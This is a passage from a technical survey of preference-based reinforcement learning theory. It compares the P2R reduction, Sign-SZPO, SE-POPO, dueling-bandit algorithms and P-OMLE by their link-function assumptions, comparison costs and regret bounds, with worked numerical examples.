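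These polynomial bounds apply to utilities that are sums of step rewards. Ren and Xie also consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, so the utility is the product of $H$ step rewards of 0 or 1. Any offline learner may then need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, or more than a million for 20 steps. As with the combination lock, the learner cannot tell from a failure which step went wrong. For other ways of combining step rewards, Ren and Xie measure how much information about the individual rewards is lost in the final label, and how much is lost when the learner plans backwards one step at a time. If both losses are moderate and the utility's form allows such planning, a polynomial number of trajectories is enough.

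## What must be assumed about the link function and the utility?

P2R's labels are only as accurate as its model of the person. Wang and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the link function is known and has a bounded slope, that the utility is in the learner's class of candidates, and that answers to repeated questions are independent. Without the two assumptions about the link, a learner may be unable to identify the best policy even if it knows the exact probability of every answer.

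### A known link function

P2R inverts the link function, so assuming the wrong link gives wrong labels. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, trace the usual theory of choice back to the 1920s. In this theory, the utility of each option varies at random, and people pick the option with the higher utility. The distribution of this variation determines the link. Normally distributed variation gives the probit link, and other distributions give the logistic and Cauchy links. Zhang and Ying consider it an open question which link describes people best.

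Up to scale, these links imply roughly the same utility differences for close comparisons but not for lopsided ones. For each link, the table shows the utility difference implied by a given share of wins, divided by the difference implied by a 70 percent share.

| Link | 70% wins | 90% wins | 99% wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Probit | 1 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Logistic | 1 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
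| Cauchy | 1 | 4.2 | 44 |

The scale of the utility does not matter, because doubling every utility doubles the value of every policy and preserves their ranking. A learner that assumes the right shape for the link function but misjudges how noisy the person's choices are will therefore still rank the policies correctly.

The link function's shape matters when an action has a random outcome. Suppose an action sometimes leads to a trajectory that beats the reference 99 percent of the time, and otherwise to one that beats it only 30 percent of the time. The action is better than the reference if the probability of getting the better trajectory is above 29 percent under the linear link, 16 percent under the logistic link, or 2 percent under the Cauchy link. Comparing the two trajectories with each other might show which link is right, but P2R compares every trajectory only with the reference.

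Even a complete set of comparisons may not be enough, as Wang and colleagues show in their Lemma 2. A learner chooses between two actions, $a$ and $b$. Action $b$ always leads to the final state $s_2$, while $a$ leads to $s_1$ with probability 0.61 and to $s_3$ with probability 0.39. The person judges only the final state, with these probabilities:

$$\Pr[s_1 \succ s_2] = 0.7, \qquad \Pr[s_2 \succ s_3] = 0.8, \qquad \Pr[s_1 \succ s_3] = 0.903.$$

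The logistic link explains all three. So does a second link, which equals $\frac12 + x$ for differences up to 0.3 and then rises with a slope of only 0.516 (with the mirror image for negative differences). The two links imply different utilities:

| | Logistic link | Second link |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of $s_1$ | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| Utility of $s_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of $s_3$ | −1.386 | −0.3 |
| Value of $a$ | −0.024 | 0.005 |
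| Value of $b$ | 0 | 0 |

The best action is $b$ under the logistic link and $a$ under the second. Collecting more answers cannot show which action is best, because both links predict the same answers.

The 2023 version of the paper swaps the two weights, putting 0.39 on $s_1$ and 0.61 on $s_3$. Action $b$ is then better than $a$ under both links, with $a$ worth −0.515 under the first and −0.105 under the second. The proof of the lemma therefore fails as printed, but swapping the weights back fixes it.

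With these two links, the best action is in doubt only if $a$ leads to $s_1$ with a probability between 0.600 and 0.621. If the link could be any increasing function, the best action would be in doubt for any probability between 0.5 and 1. The person prefers $s_2$ to $s_3$ more often than $s_1$ to $s_2$, so the utility gap between $s_2$ and $s_3$ must be larger than the gap between $s_1$ and $s_2$, but it could be slightly larger or a hundred times larger. Below 0.5, $b$ is better under every increasing link.

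The lemma also depends on having so few outcomes. Suppose a fourth state beats $s_3$ 70 percent of the time, so that it must lie as far above $s_3$ as $s_1$ lies above $s_2$. The logistic link predicts that $s_2$ beats this state 63 percent of the time, and the second link predicts 60 percent, so enough comparisons would show which link is wrong. A learner with a rich set of trajectories may therefore learn the link along with the utility, although Theorem 4 does not cover this. If every action had a deterministic outcome, the learner would not need the link, because the order of the outcomes would determine the best action.

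### A link function with a slope

Lemma 3 of Wang and colleagues concerns a person who never makes a mistake. The link is then a step function, equal to 1 for any positive difference in utility and 0 for any negative one. Suppose this person prefers $s_1$ to $s_2$ and $s_2$ to $s_3$. Action $b$ leads to $s_2$ as before, and $a$ leads to $s_1$ or $s_3$ with equal probability. If the utilities of $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are 0.5, 0 and −1, then $a$ is worth −0.25 and $b$ is better. If they are 1, 0 and −0.5, then $a$ is worth 0.25 and is better. The person gives the same answers in both cases, so the answers can't reveal which action is better.

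If a person's choices follow the logistic link, they distinguish the two sets of utilities. With the first set, $s_1$ beats $s_2$ 62 percent of the time and $s_2$ beats $s_3$ 73 percent of the time. With the second set, the two percentages are swapped. The learner can measure the size of a difference in utility only because the person sometimes picks the worse option, and does so less often when the difference is large. A perfectly consistent person's comparisons would reveal only the order of the states, no matter how many states were compared.

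The slope bound also excludes links that are flat in places. One example is the linear link $(1+x)/2$ capped at 1, under which the person always prefers a trajectory whose utility is higher by 1 or more. P2R cannot distinguish a trajectory 1.6 above the reference from one 3 above it, since both win every comparison. If another trajectory lies 0.8 above the reference, a learner could measure the 1.6 gap in two steps by comparing that trajectory with each of the other two. The better trajectory would win 90 percent of the comparisons in each step. But P2R uses the same reference throughout, so it needs the link to have a positive slope over the whole range from $-H$ to $H$. The logistic link always does, though its slope becomes very small at the ends of a long range, which increases the number of comparisons.

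### Learning with an unknown link

Zhang and Ying's algorithm, Sign-SZPO, works without knowing the link. It is not a reduction, because it never estimates a reward and does not use a reward-based algorithm. It adjusts the policy directly. The policy has $d$ adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and each iteration works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a random direction $v$ and moves the parameters a small distance $\mu$ along it, which gives a second policy.
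2. It runs both policies to collect $N$ pairs of batches, each with $D$ trajectories from one policy.
3. For each pair, the oracle chooses the batch it prefers.
4. If the second policy wins most of the $N$ votes, the algorithm moves the original parameters along $v$. Otherwise it moves them in the opposite direction.

The algorithm needs only the sign of the difference in value between the two policies. The step size does not depend on how often the preferred policy wins, so the algorithm never has to convert a share of wins into a utility. If the signs are right, the steps increase the value on average. For a normally distributed $v$, the average improvement per unit of step size is about 0.8 times the length of the gradient of the value.

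However, comparisons of single trajectories can give the wrong sign. Zhang and Ying compare a policy that always earns 1 with a policy that earns 2 with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise gambles, earning 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8. The second policy has value $1 + \epsilon$, so it is better whenever $\epsilon > 0$. But a person who always prefers the trajectory with the higher utility picks it with probability $0.2 + 0.8\epsilon$, which is below one half until $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.375. With a logistic link, the probability is below one half until $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.277. The bandit arms P and Q had the same problem: the arm with the higher mean lost most of its comparisons.

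Zhang and Ying avoid it by changing what the oracle compares. Their oracle judges two batches by their average utilities:

$$\Pr[\mathcal{D}_1 \succ \mathcal{D}_0] = \sigma\big(\bar r(\mathcal{D}_1) - \bar r(\mathcal{D}_0)\big).$$

As the batches grow, their averages approach the values of the two policies, and the better policy wins most comparisons. If the person always prefers the higher average, the better policy in the example with $\epsilon = 0.1$ wins 28 percent of comparisons between single trajectories and nearly 70 percent of comparisons between batches of 100.

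This is why Lemma 2 does not apply. In a comparison of single trajectories, $a$ beats $b$ with probability $0.61 \times 0.7 + 0.39 \times 0.2 = 0.505$ under both links, so Sign-SZPO with $D = 1$ would tend to choose $a$ even when $b$ is better. A batch of 100 trajectories from $a$, with 61 ending in $s_1$ and 39 in $s_3$, has an average utility of −0.024 in the first case and 0.005 in the second, so an oracle that compares averages would slightly favour $b$ in the first and $a$ in the second. Its answers contain information about gambles that the three probabilities in the lemma do not.

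But Sign-SZPO gives the person a harder task than P2R does. In P2R, the person judges one trajectory at a time and the reward-based algorithm does the averaging, whereas in Sign-SZPO the person has to average the utilities over a batch. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to do this accurately for large batches. In the Lemma 2 example, each batch would need more than 2,000 trajectories for the difference in value to be as large as the typical random variation in the batch's average utility.

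The proof assumes that the link is smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing, with a positive slope at zero, and that the value of the policy changes smoothly with its parameters. If the algorithm runs for $T$ iterations, chooses $\mu$ suitably and returns one of its policies at random, the average length of the gradient at that policy is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d}\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{T}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_D^*}\right),$$

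up to logarithmic factors. Here $\varepsilon_D^*$ is the difference in value below which comparisons of batches may favour the worse policy. Zhang and Ying prove that it is at most of order $H/\sqrt{D}$. The bound uses the slope of the link only at zero, while P2R's guarantee needs a slope everywhere, because Sign-SZPO compares policies that are close together.

This is a weaker guarantee than P2R's. A small gradient means that small changes to the parameters cannot improve the policy much, but a very different policy could still be far better. The bound also improves slowly. Halving the second term takes 16 times as many pairs of batches, and halving the bound on the third takes batches 16 times as large.

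Zhang and Ying tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and simulated the answers with either a logistic link or a linear link cut off at 0 and 1. ZPG, an earlier algorithm of theirs, also tries random directions but converts shares of wins into utilities, assuming a logistic link in both cases. Another method fitted a reward model under the same assumption, then trained the policy on it with PPO, a standard reward-based algorithm. An evolution strategy, which keeps whichever policy wins, used no link. The table shows the average return of the final policies over 50 runs.

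| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper when its assumption about the link was wrong, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each. The wrong assumption probably explains most of ZPG's loss, but the change of link may also have made the answers less informative, since the evolution strategy makes no assumption about the link and still lost more than 400 points on Hopper. The reward model did badly even with the correct link. Zhang and Ying report that PPO kept raising the predicted reward while the true return fell below that of the initial policy.

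These experiments do not test the batches. The algorithms compared one pair of single trajectories per iteration, and Zhang and Ying explain that this was enough because the robots' movements are mostly deterministic. For each pair, 101 simulated judges voted, which made the answers less noisy than a single person's. If each judge is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. In a smaller test, a grid world with random transitions, Sign-SZPO almost matched the best method under the logistic link. ZPG reached a similar final return under the linear link but learned more slowly.

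### A utility in the learner's class

Even with the right link function, P2R must assume realizability, which means that the true utility is among its candidates. It needs this assumption to label trajectories without querying for comparisons.

If the class is too small, P2R can return wrong labels without any sign of a problem. In the earlier run with two trips per episode, P2R labeled the second trajectory 0.76 without asking the person, because none of the candidates depended on the order of the trips. Suppose the order matters to the person, and the second trajectory is worth only 0.4 more than the reference. The label is then off by 0.36, which exceeds the error of 0.2 that the reward-based algorithm tolerates. P2R would never ask about this trajectory, so it would never detect the error.

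A mismatch is easier to notice when it affects a trajectory that P2R queries. If comparisons of the third trajectory had given a label of 2.5, no candidate would have fitted it, because both weights are at most 1. P2R would have removed every candidate and could not have continued.

The proof tolerates a very small mismatch. The limit $\beta$ allows for errors in the labels, and it can also allow for a class whose best candidate is wrong by an amount of order $g(\varepsilon)/\sqrt{d}$ on each trajectory. With the proof's constants, this is only about 0.002 for the two-trip robot. A larger class is safer but usually has a larger eluder dimension, so it needs more comparisons. The learner could also compare some trajectories on which the candidates agree, to check the class.

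### Whether people compare total reward

Most methods assume that people compare the total reward of two trajectories or shorter segments. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) proposes instead that people prefer the segment with less regret. Regret here means the value lost through bad decisions within one segment, not the loss that a learner accumulates over many rounds. An action $a$ in state $s$ has regret $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, the difference between the value of the best action and the value of $a$.

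Three trips of the original two-step robot show the difference:

| Trip | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, wet floor, slow | 1.5 | 0 |
| Long route, dry floor, fast | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Short route, dry floor, slow | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who compares total rewards is indifferent between the three trips. Someone who compares regret prefers the first, in which the robot made the best choices but was unlucky. The long route has a regret of 0.3 because its value is 1.5 and the short route's is 1.8. Under a logistic link, someone who compares regret would choose the first trip over the second 57 percent of the time and over the third 62 percent.

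Knox and colleagues collected preferences from people and found that regret explained them better than total reward did. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that assuming the regret model also led to learned rewards that agreed better with people's aims. It discusses a third model with the same advantage, in which people judge a segment by its reward plus the change in value from its first state to its last.

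Participants in Knox and colleagues' study judged a deterministic task, which limits what the result implies for P2R. In a deterministic task, total reward and regret give the same preferences between segments that start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. They can differ for shorter segments, which may start or end in better or worse positions. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example of two segments with the same total reward of −2, although most readers would probably prefer one of them. P2R compares complete episodes, for which the two models differ only if the environment is random, and the study did not test this case.

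P2R could still find the best policy if people compared trajectories by regret. For complete episodes from the same starting state, a policy's average regret equals the best policy's value minus that policy's value. For example, a robot that takes the short route and always goes fast makes a mistake only on a wet floor. This mistake happens in 40 percent of episodes and has a regret of 0.5, so the average regret is 0.2. That equals the best policy's value of 1.8 minus this policy's value of 1.6. P2R's labels would estimate negative regret plus a constant, so the policy with the highest average label would also have the highest value.

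This argument has two limits. First, the class of candidates must contain the negative regret. Even if the reward is linear in a few features, the regret may not be, because it also depends on what can happen later in the episode. Second, the labels apply only to the environment in which the person judged the trajectories. If the short route became wet every time, both routes would have a value of 1.5, but the long route would still score 0.3 lower under the old labels.

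Researchers have responded to the evidence in different ways. Contrastive preference learning, a method from 2023, assumes that people compare regret and learns a policy directly from their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* instead considers how to bring people's answers closer to the model the algorithm assumes. It notes that the total-reward model remains attractive because it makes learning a reward simpler and much existing research builds on it.

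### Repeated answers and different people

If one person compared a pair $m$ times and always gave the same answer, P2R's label would be as extreme as possible. In the run with two trips, the first trajectory would have received a label of 4 or −4 instead of 0.79.

Wang and colleagues express a similar doubt about their extension to rankings. In the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises the Bradley-Terry model to rankings of $K$ trajectories, comparisons of disjoint pairs within one ranking are independent. A learner could therefore submit $K/2$ copies of a trajectory and $K/2$ copies of the reference, and obtain $K/2$ independent comparisons from one ranking. Wang and colleagues consider it unlikely that a person would rank identical copies independently, so this method may not reduce the number of queries in practice.

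Asking different people for comparisons works only if they share a utility. Suppose 30 percent of them rate a trajectory 4 higher than the reference and 70 percent rate it 1 lower. On average, they rate it 0.5 higher. But under a logistic link, the trajectory wins only $0.3 \times 0.982 + 0.7 \times 0.269 \approx 48$ percent of comparisons, so P2R gives it a label of about −0.07. P2R avoids this kind of error for random outcomes by inverting the link separately for each trajectory, but here the comparisons are averaged across people before P2R can invert the link.

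### Several imperfect sources

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study people or automated judges who approximately share one utility. In each of $K$ episodes, the learner runs its own policy and a fixed reference policy, and $M$ sources each compare the two trajectories. An ideal oracle would prefer the learner's trajectory with probability $p_k^*$, but source $m$ prefers it with probability $p_k^m$. The deviations must stay within a budget $\omega$ for every source:

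$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k^m - p_k^*| \le \omega.$$

The deviations may depend on the history and may all point in the same direction. Different sources' answers about the same pair must be independent given the two trajectories.

Shi and colleagues measure regret in the ideal oracle's probability of preferring the learner's policy to the reference policy, not in utility. They therefore need no lower bound on the link's slope, but they still assume that the link is known and does not rise too steeply. This objective also removes the ambiguity in Lemma 2, since $a$ beats $b$ with probability 0.505 under both links. But it can favour a policy with lower utility, just as counting wins favoured arm P over arm Q.

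No algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\max\{\sqrt{K/M}, \omega\}$, up to logarithmic factors. The first term reflects random noise, which more sources reduce. To prove the second term, Shi and colleagues use two actions. One equals the reference, and the other beats it with probability $\frac12 + \omega/K$. Every source answers at random, so the learner gets no information about which action is better. Each source deviates from the ideal oracle by only $\omega/K$ per episode, which is within the budget. The learner can do no better than pick the worse action about half the time, so its regret is about $\omega/2$ however many sources it has.

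Pooling all the answers as if they were unbiased can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which pooling gives regret of order $\omega\sqrt{K}$, capped at the maximum of $K$. The bias shifts the fitted comparison function, and a confidence set that allows only for random noise may exclude the true function. The learner then keeps choosing policies that look good only because of the bias.

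Their own algorithm, RL-MSIP, gives less weight to episodes whose trajectories differ strongly from earlier data, because a biased answer there could change the estimate most. If the transitions are known and the utility is linear in $d$ features, its regret is at most of order $d\sqrt{K/M} + d\omega$. With $K = 10{,}000$ episodes, $M = 25$ sources and a budget of $\omega = 50$, the average deviation can be at most half a percentage point. Ignoring constants and the factor $d$, the bound is then $20 + 50 = 70$, while the regret from simple pooling can reach 5,000. Unknown transitions add a term of order $\sqrt{K}$, which more sources do not reduce because they all judge the same trajectories.

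The budget fits occasional mistakes better than lasting differences in taste, such as Shi and colleagues' example of annotators who disagree about how long a language model's answers should be. If such a difference shifts a source's probabilities by 5 percentage points in every episode, the budget must be at least $0.05K$, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The algorithm also needs an upper limit on $\omega$ in advance. If the limit is too low, the only remaining guarantee is that regret cannot exceed $K$.

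## How many comparisons does the reduction cost, and can the cost be cut?

P2R's bound on comparisons, $d^2/(\alpha^2 g(\varepsilon)^2)$, does not grow with the number of episodes, but it can be enormous even for a small problem. Take 10 states, 5 actions, episodes of 10 steps and a target of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and let the person compare single steps under a logistic link. With UCBVI-BF as the reward-based algorithm, the bounds of Wang and colleagues come to

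$$\frac{H^3|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{\varepsilon^2} = 5 \times 10^6 \text{ episodes} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{H^2|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|^2}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2} \approx 6.5 \times 10^8 \text{ comparisons},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. At ten seconds per comparison, one person would need about 200 years without a break. P2R has no overhead in episodes, but here its bound allows about 130 comparisons for every episode.

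| Factor | Value in this problem | Multiplies the count by |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension, $d^2$ | $d = 50$ | 2,500 |
| Slope, $1/\alpha^2$ | $\alpha = 0.197$ | 26 |
| Tolerance, $1/g(\varepsilon)^2$ | $g = \varepsilon/H = 0.01$ | 10,000 |

The general proof requires more comparisons than this problem does. A learner could compare each of the 50 state-action pairs with the reference until every label was accurate to 0.01. That takes about 260,000 comparisons per pair, or $1.3 \times 10^7$ in total, which is a fiftieth of the bound. The proof requires labels that are $\sqrt{d}$ times more accurate because small errors add up in the confidence set. This extra accuracy is unnecessary in a tabular problem, where the label of one pair does not affect the label of another.

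### Dimension

The free constant that P2R adds to each candidate barely changes the dimension of linear and tabular classes, but for other classes the bound on the dimension rises to order $H d^{1.5}/\varepsilon_0$. With $d = 10$, $H = 10$ and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is about 3,000, and the factor $d^2$ in the number of comparisons rises from 100 to $10^7$. Wang and colleagues give no example of a class that comes close to this bound, so it may be far too high.

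### The range of the utility

The slope of the logistic link matters little in the tabular example because a single step's reward lies between 0 and 1. If the person compares whole episodes of ten steps, the episodes' utilities can differ by up to 10, and the link is almost flat at a difference that large.

| Largest difference in utility | Slope $\alpha$ | $1/\alpha$ | $1/\alpha^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
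| 1 | 0.197 | 5 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 150 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 22,000 | $5 \times 10^8$ |

A trajectory that is 10 better than the reference loses about one comparison in 22,000, and a trajectory that is 9 better loses about one in 8,100. The learner can distinguish the two only by these rare losses, so it needs a great many comparisons to observe enough of them.

Even so, $1/\alpha^2$ overstates the difficulty. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which treats every answer as if it were as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. An answer that almost always goes the same way varies much less. If $x$ is the true difference, the share of wins over $m$ comparisons has variance $\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))/m$, and for the logistic link $\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$ is exactly the slope $\sigma'(x)$. Inverting the link divides the error by the slope, so the typical error of the label is

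$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(x)}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma'(x)}{m}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m\,\sigma'(x)}}.$$

The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy therefore grows as $1/\alpha$. An inequality that accounts for the variance would reduce the last row of the table from $5 \times 10^8$ to about 22,000. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues report a similar improvement for linear utilities fitted by maximum likelihood. The width of their confidence set grows as $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, compared with $1/\alpha$ in an earlier analysis.

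The slope also depends on how consistent the person is. Suppose the link is $\sigma(cx)$, where a larger $c$ means fewer mistakes. For differences of up to 10, the factor $1/\alpha^2$ is about $5 \times 10^8$ at $c = 1$, 2,600 at $c = 0.1$ and 160,000 at $c = 0.01$. A fairly inconsistent person is the easiest to learn from, because a very consistent person almost always picks the better option when the difference is large, whatever its exact size, and a very inconsistent one answers almost at random.

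### Comparing good with good

Wang and colleagues conjecture that a local measure of the link's slope could replace the bound over the whole range, which might remove the exponential dependence on $H$. There is good reason to expect this, because the link is steepest for small differences. Suppose two trajectories have rewards 10 and 9.5 above the reference's. To tell them apart at two standard errors, P2R would have to compare each with the reference about 550,000 times. Comparing them directly with each other would take about 67 comparisons.

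Measuring a large difference in small steps, as in the example with the capped linear link, would also take fewer comparisons. If there are trajectories with utilities 1, 2, 3, ..., 10 above the reference, measuring the full difference of 10 to accuracy $\eta$ in steps would take about $510/\eta^2$ comparisons by the variance formula above, against $22{,}000/\eta^2$ for direct comparisons with the reference. But the learner has to find the intermediate trajectories first, and a utility like the combination lock has none.

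Research on language models has used the same idea. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, study a one-step problem in which a model receives a prompt and produces a response. Many training methods compare the current model's response with one from the model as it was before training. Once the current model is clearly better, it wins nearly every comparison, even when its response is far from the best available. The comparisons then provide little information about how to improve it further.

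Their algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the comparison model at intervals:

1. It starts with the initial model as the comparison model.
2. It trains a new model to win comparisons against the comparison model, with a bonus that encourages exploration.
3. It makes the resulting model the new comparison model and repeats step 2.

Let $R$ be the width of the range of rewards. If the best response is far better than the comparison model's, it wins almost every time. A model that wins nearly as often wins much more than half of the time, so its reward must exceed the comparison model's by at least some constant. The comparison model is therefore close to the best after about $R$ intervals. From then on, as long as a response's reward is at most 1 higher than the comparison model's, its shortfall in reward is at most $20R$ times its shortfall in the probability of winning. The factor $20R$ replaces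 a factor exponential in $R$.

The total number of samples is of order $d R^7 \log|\mathcal{R}|/\varepsilon^2$, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d$ is the number of features in a linear model of the preference probabilities. Chen and colleagues present this as the first bound for online RLHF that is polynomial in the reward range $R$, and extend it to more general preference models. But $R^7$ grows quickly. At $R = 5$ it is about 78,000, compared with 23,000 for $1/\alpha^2$. At $R = 10$ it is $10^7$, which is less than the $5 \times 10^8$ for $1/\alpha^2$ but much more than the 22,000 for $1/\alpha$. It only falls below $e^R$ when $R$ exceeds about 21.

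Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the comparison model separately, with a standard method that starts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One version drew both responses from the latest model, and the other drew one of them from the initial model. After three rounds of training, the first version beat the initial model 91.2 percent of the time and the second 89.4 percent. Chen and colleagues also report that the rewards of the second version hardly changed between the second and third rounds, which fits the explanation that its comparisons had become uninformative. (Their table gives the second version the higher average reward in the third round, but this contradicts both their text and their main results, so the two figures are probably swapped.)

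### Two results for bandits

Two papers from September 2026 remove the exponential factor from the main term of the regret in one-step problems with general classes of utilities. In both, the learner chooses the two options together so that both approach the best one. The difference in their utilities then approaches zero, where the logistic link has a slope of 1/4.

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, propose an algorithm called GINOP. In each round it fits a utility $\hat f$ to all the answers so far and picks the pair of arms that maximises

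$$\hat f(x) + \hat f(x') + \omega(x, x').$$

The term $\omega(x,x')$ is how much the remaining candidates disagree about the difference in utility between $x$ and $x'$. This is zero when the arms are identical, so the bonus steers the algorithm away from comparing an arm with itself until it has little left to learn.

The proof shows that the regret of a round is at most $\omega$ for the chosen pair. A pair with a large difference in utility gives little information, but it must contain a bad arm and so has high regret. The algorithm therefore cannot choose many such pairs unless its total regret is large. This gives an inequality of the form $\mathrm{Reg} \le a + b\sqrt{\mathrm{Reg}}$, where only $b$ contains the worst slope. Solving it gives a bound of order $a + b^2$, where $a$ grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and $b^2$ only logarithmically.

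Using the usual eluder dimension would have weakened this result. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a 2025 lower bound by Bakhtiari and colleagues, according to which that dimension necessarily grows with $1/\alpha$ when a nonlinear link is applied to a linear function. They therefore define a new version that weights each error by the link's slope at the true difference in utility, so errors on lopsided comparisons count for less. For $d$ linear features, the new dimension is still about $d$.

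The other algorithm is SI-CDB, from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. It picks its first arm greedily, as the best arm according to the fitted utility $r_1$. It then chooses the second arm $b$, together with a candidate utility $r$ that still fits the data, to maximise

$$r_1(b) + 2\big[(r_1(a) - r_1(b)) - (r(a) - r(b))\big],$$

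where $a$ is the first arm. The first term favours an arm that already looks good, and the second favours one that might be much better than it looks. Zhang and colleagues divide the rounds into those in which the chosen utilities predict the difference between the arms well and those in which they don't. In rounds of the first kind, both arms are nearly optimal and the link is steep. Rounds of the second kind may be uninformative, but their number grows only logarithmically with $T$.

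For linear utilities with $d$ features, both bounds have a main term that grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and an additional term that still contains the worst slope. The table lists their values for $d = 10$ and a reward range of 10, again without constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Main term | Additional term | Rounds until the main term is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GINOP | $2d\sqrt{T}$ | $d^3/\alpha \approx 2 \times 10^7$ | $10^{12}$ |
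| SI-CDB | $d\sqrt{5T}$ | $25d^2/\alpha^2 \approx 10^{12}$ | $3 \times 10^{21}$ |

Both papers call the additional term lower-order, which is correct as $T$ goes to infinity. But in any real application with this reward range, it would be far larger than the main term. With a range of 2 it is much less of a problem, because SI-CDB's main term becomes the larger one after about 800,000 rounds.

The additional terms may be loose. In simulations with 30 arms and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than the earlier methods for linear, kernel-based and neural utilities, except the kernel-based MR-LPF, which did about as well. MR-LPF is the only one of those earlier methods whose bound avoids the worst slope. The simulations were too short to test the main term, but they suggest that choosing two good arms to compare helps after far fewer rounds than are needed to prove a benefit.

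These results support the conjecture for one-step problems but do not settle it for P2R, because P2R takes its reference from a random policy and never replaces it. As the learner improves, its trajectories move further from the reference and the comparisons become less informative. SE-POPO and the two bandit algorithms avoid this problem. A version of P2R that periodically replaced its reference might avoid it too, but it would have to measure the difference between the old and new references to keep its labels consistent. Chen and colleagues left multi-turn conversations to future work, and nobody seems to have extended the 2026 bounds to multi-step problems.

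### A white-box alternative

Wang and colleagues blame part of P2R's cost on its black-box design. To show what a white-box method can save, they modified OMLE, the algorithm that keeps every transition model and reward function compatible with the data. Their version, P-OMLE, works as follows:

1. It finds the policy, transition model and reward function that together promise the highest value relative to a reference trajectory.
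2. It runs this policy once and has the person compare the resulting trajectory with the reference, a single time.
3. It runs the exploration policies to learn more about the transitions.
4. It discards the reward functions that make the person's answers much less likely than the best-fitting one does, and the transition models that make the observed transitions much less likely.

P2R needs $m$ repetitions because it turns each trajectory's answers into a separate label. P-OMLE uses the likelihood of all the answers together instead of computing labels, so a single answer about one trajectory can add to the information from answers about others.

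With P2R, OMLE needs on the order of $d^3/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons, if one ignores the difference between the dimensions with and without the free constant. For P-OMLE, the bound on both episodes and comparisons is

$$\frac{H^2 d_P N^2 \ln|\mathcal{P}|}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H^2 d \ln|\mathcal{R}|}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $d_P$ measures the complexity of the transitions, $N$ is the number of exploration policies and $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of transition models. Wang and colleagues describe this as an improvement from cubic to linear dependence on $d$.

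The improvement is smaller than it seems. For linear utilities, $\ln|\mathcal{R}|$ is roughly proportional to the number of features, $d$, so P-OMLE's second term grows as $d^2$. That term also has a factor of $H^2$ that P2R's bound lacks. With 10 features and 10 steps, $H^2 d^2$ is 10,000 and $d^3$ is 1,000, so P2R has the better bound. P-OMLE's second term is smaller than $d^3$ only when $d$ exceeds about $H^2$, or 100 features in this example.

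The first term is a further disadvantage because P-OMLE requests a comparison in every round, even when the answer can't provide any more information about the utility. For example, if a robot has to learn its way around a complicated building, its owner must keep comparing trips until the robot has learned the layout, even if the owner's preferences became clear on the first day.

### Rankings

If the person ranks $K$ trajectories at once, the bound for P2R falls by a factor of $\min\{K, m\}$. In the tabular example, a ranking of ten items would replace five comparisons, reducing the count from $6.5 \times 10^8$ to $1.3 \times 10^8$. This reduction requires people to rank identical copies independently, and Wang and colleagues doubt that they would.

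The count also treats a ranking of ten items as one query, even though ranking ten takes much more effort than comparing two. Rankings help P-OMLE even less, because they reduce only the part of its bound that concerns the utility. The algorithm still needs enough rounds to learn the transitions.

### Randomised exploration

P-OMLE and OMLE also have to search over all combinations of policies, models and rewards. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, by Wu and Sun (2023), avoids such a search by adding random noise, for problems with linear transitions. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues do the same for any problem in which an ordinary reward-based algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy. Each round of their method, Randomized Preference Optimization, has four steps:

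1. It fits the weights of a linear utility to the answers so far.
2. It draws random weights from a normal distribution around the fitted ones, with more spread in the directions that the answers have covered poorly.
3. It runs the reward-based algorithm on the utility with these random weights.
4. It has the person compare a trajectory of the new policy with one of the previous policy.

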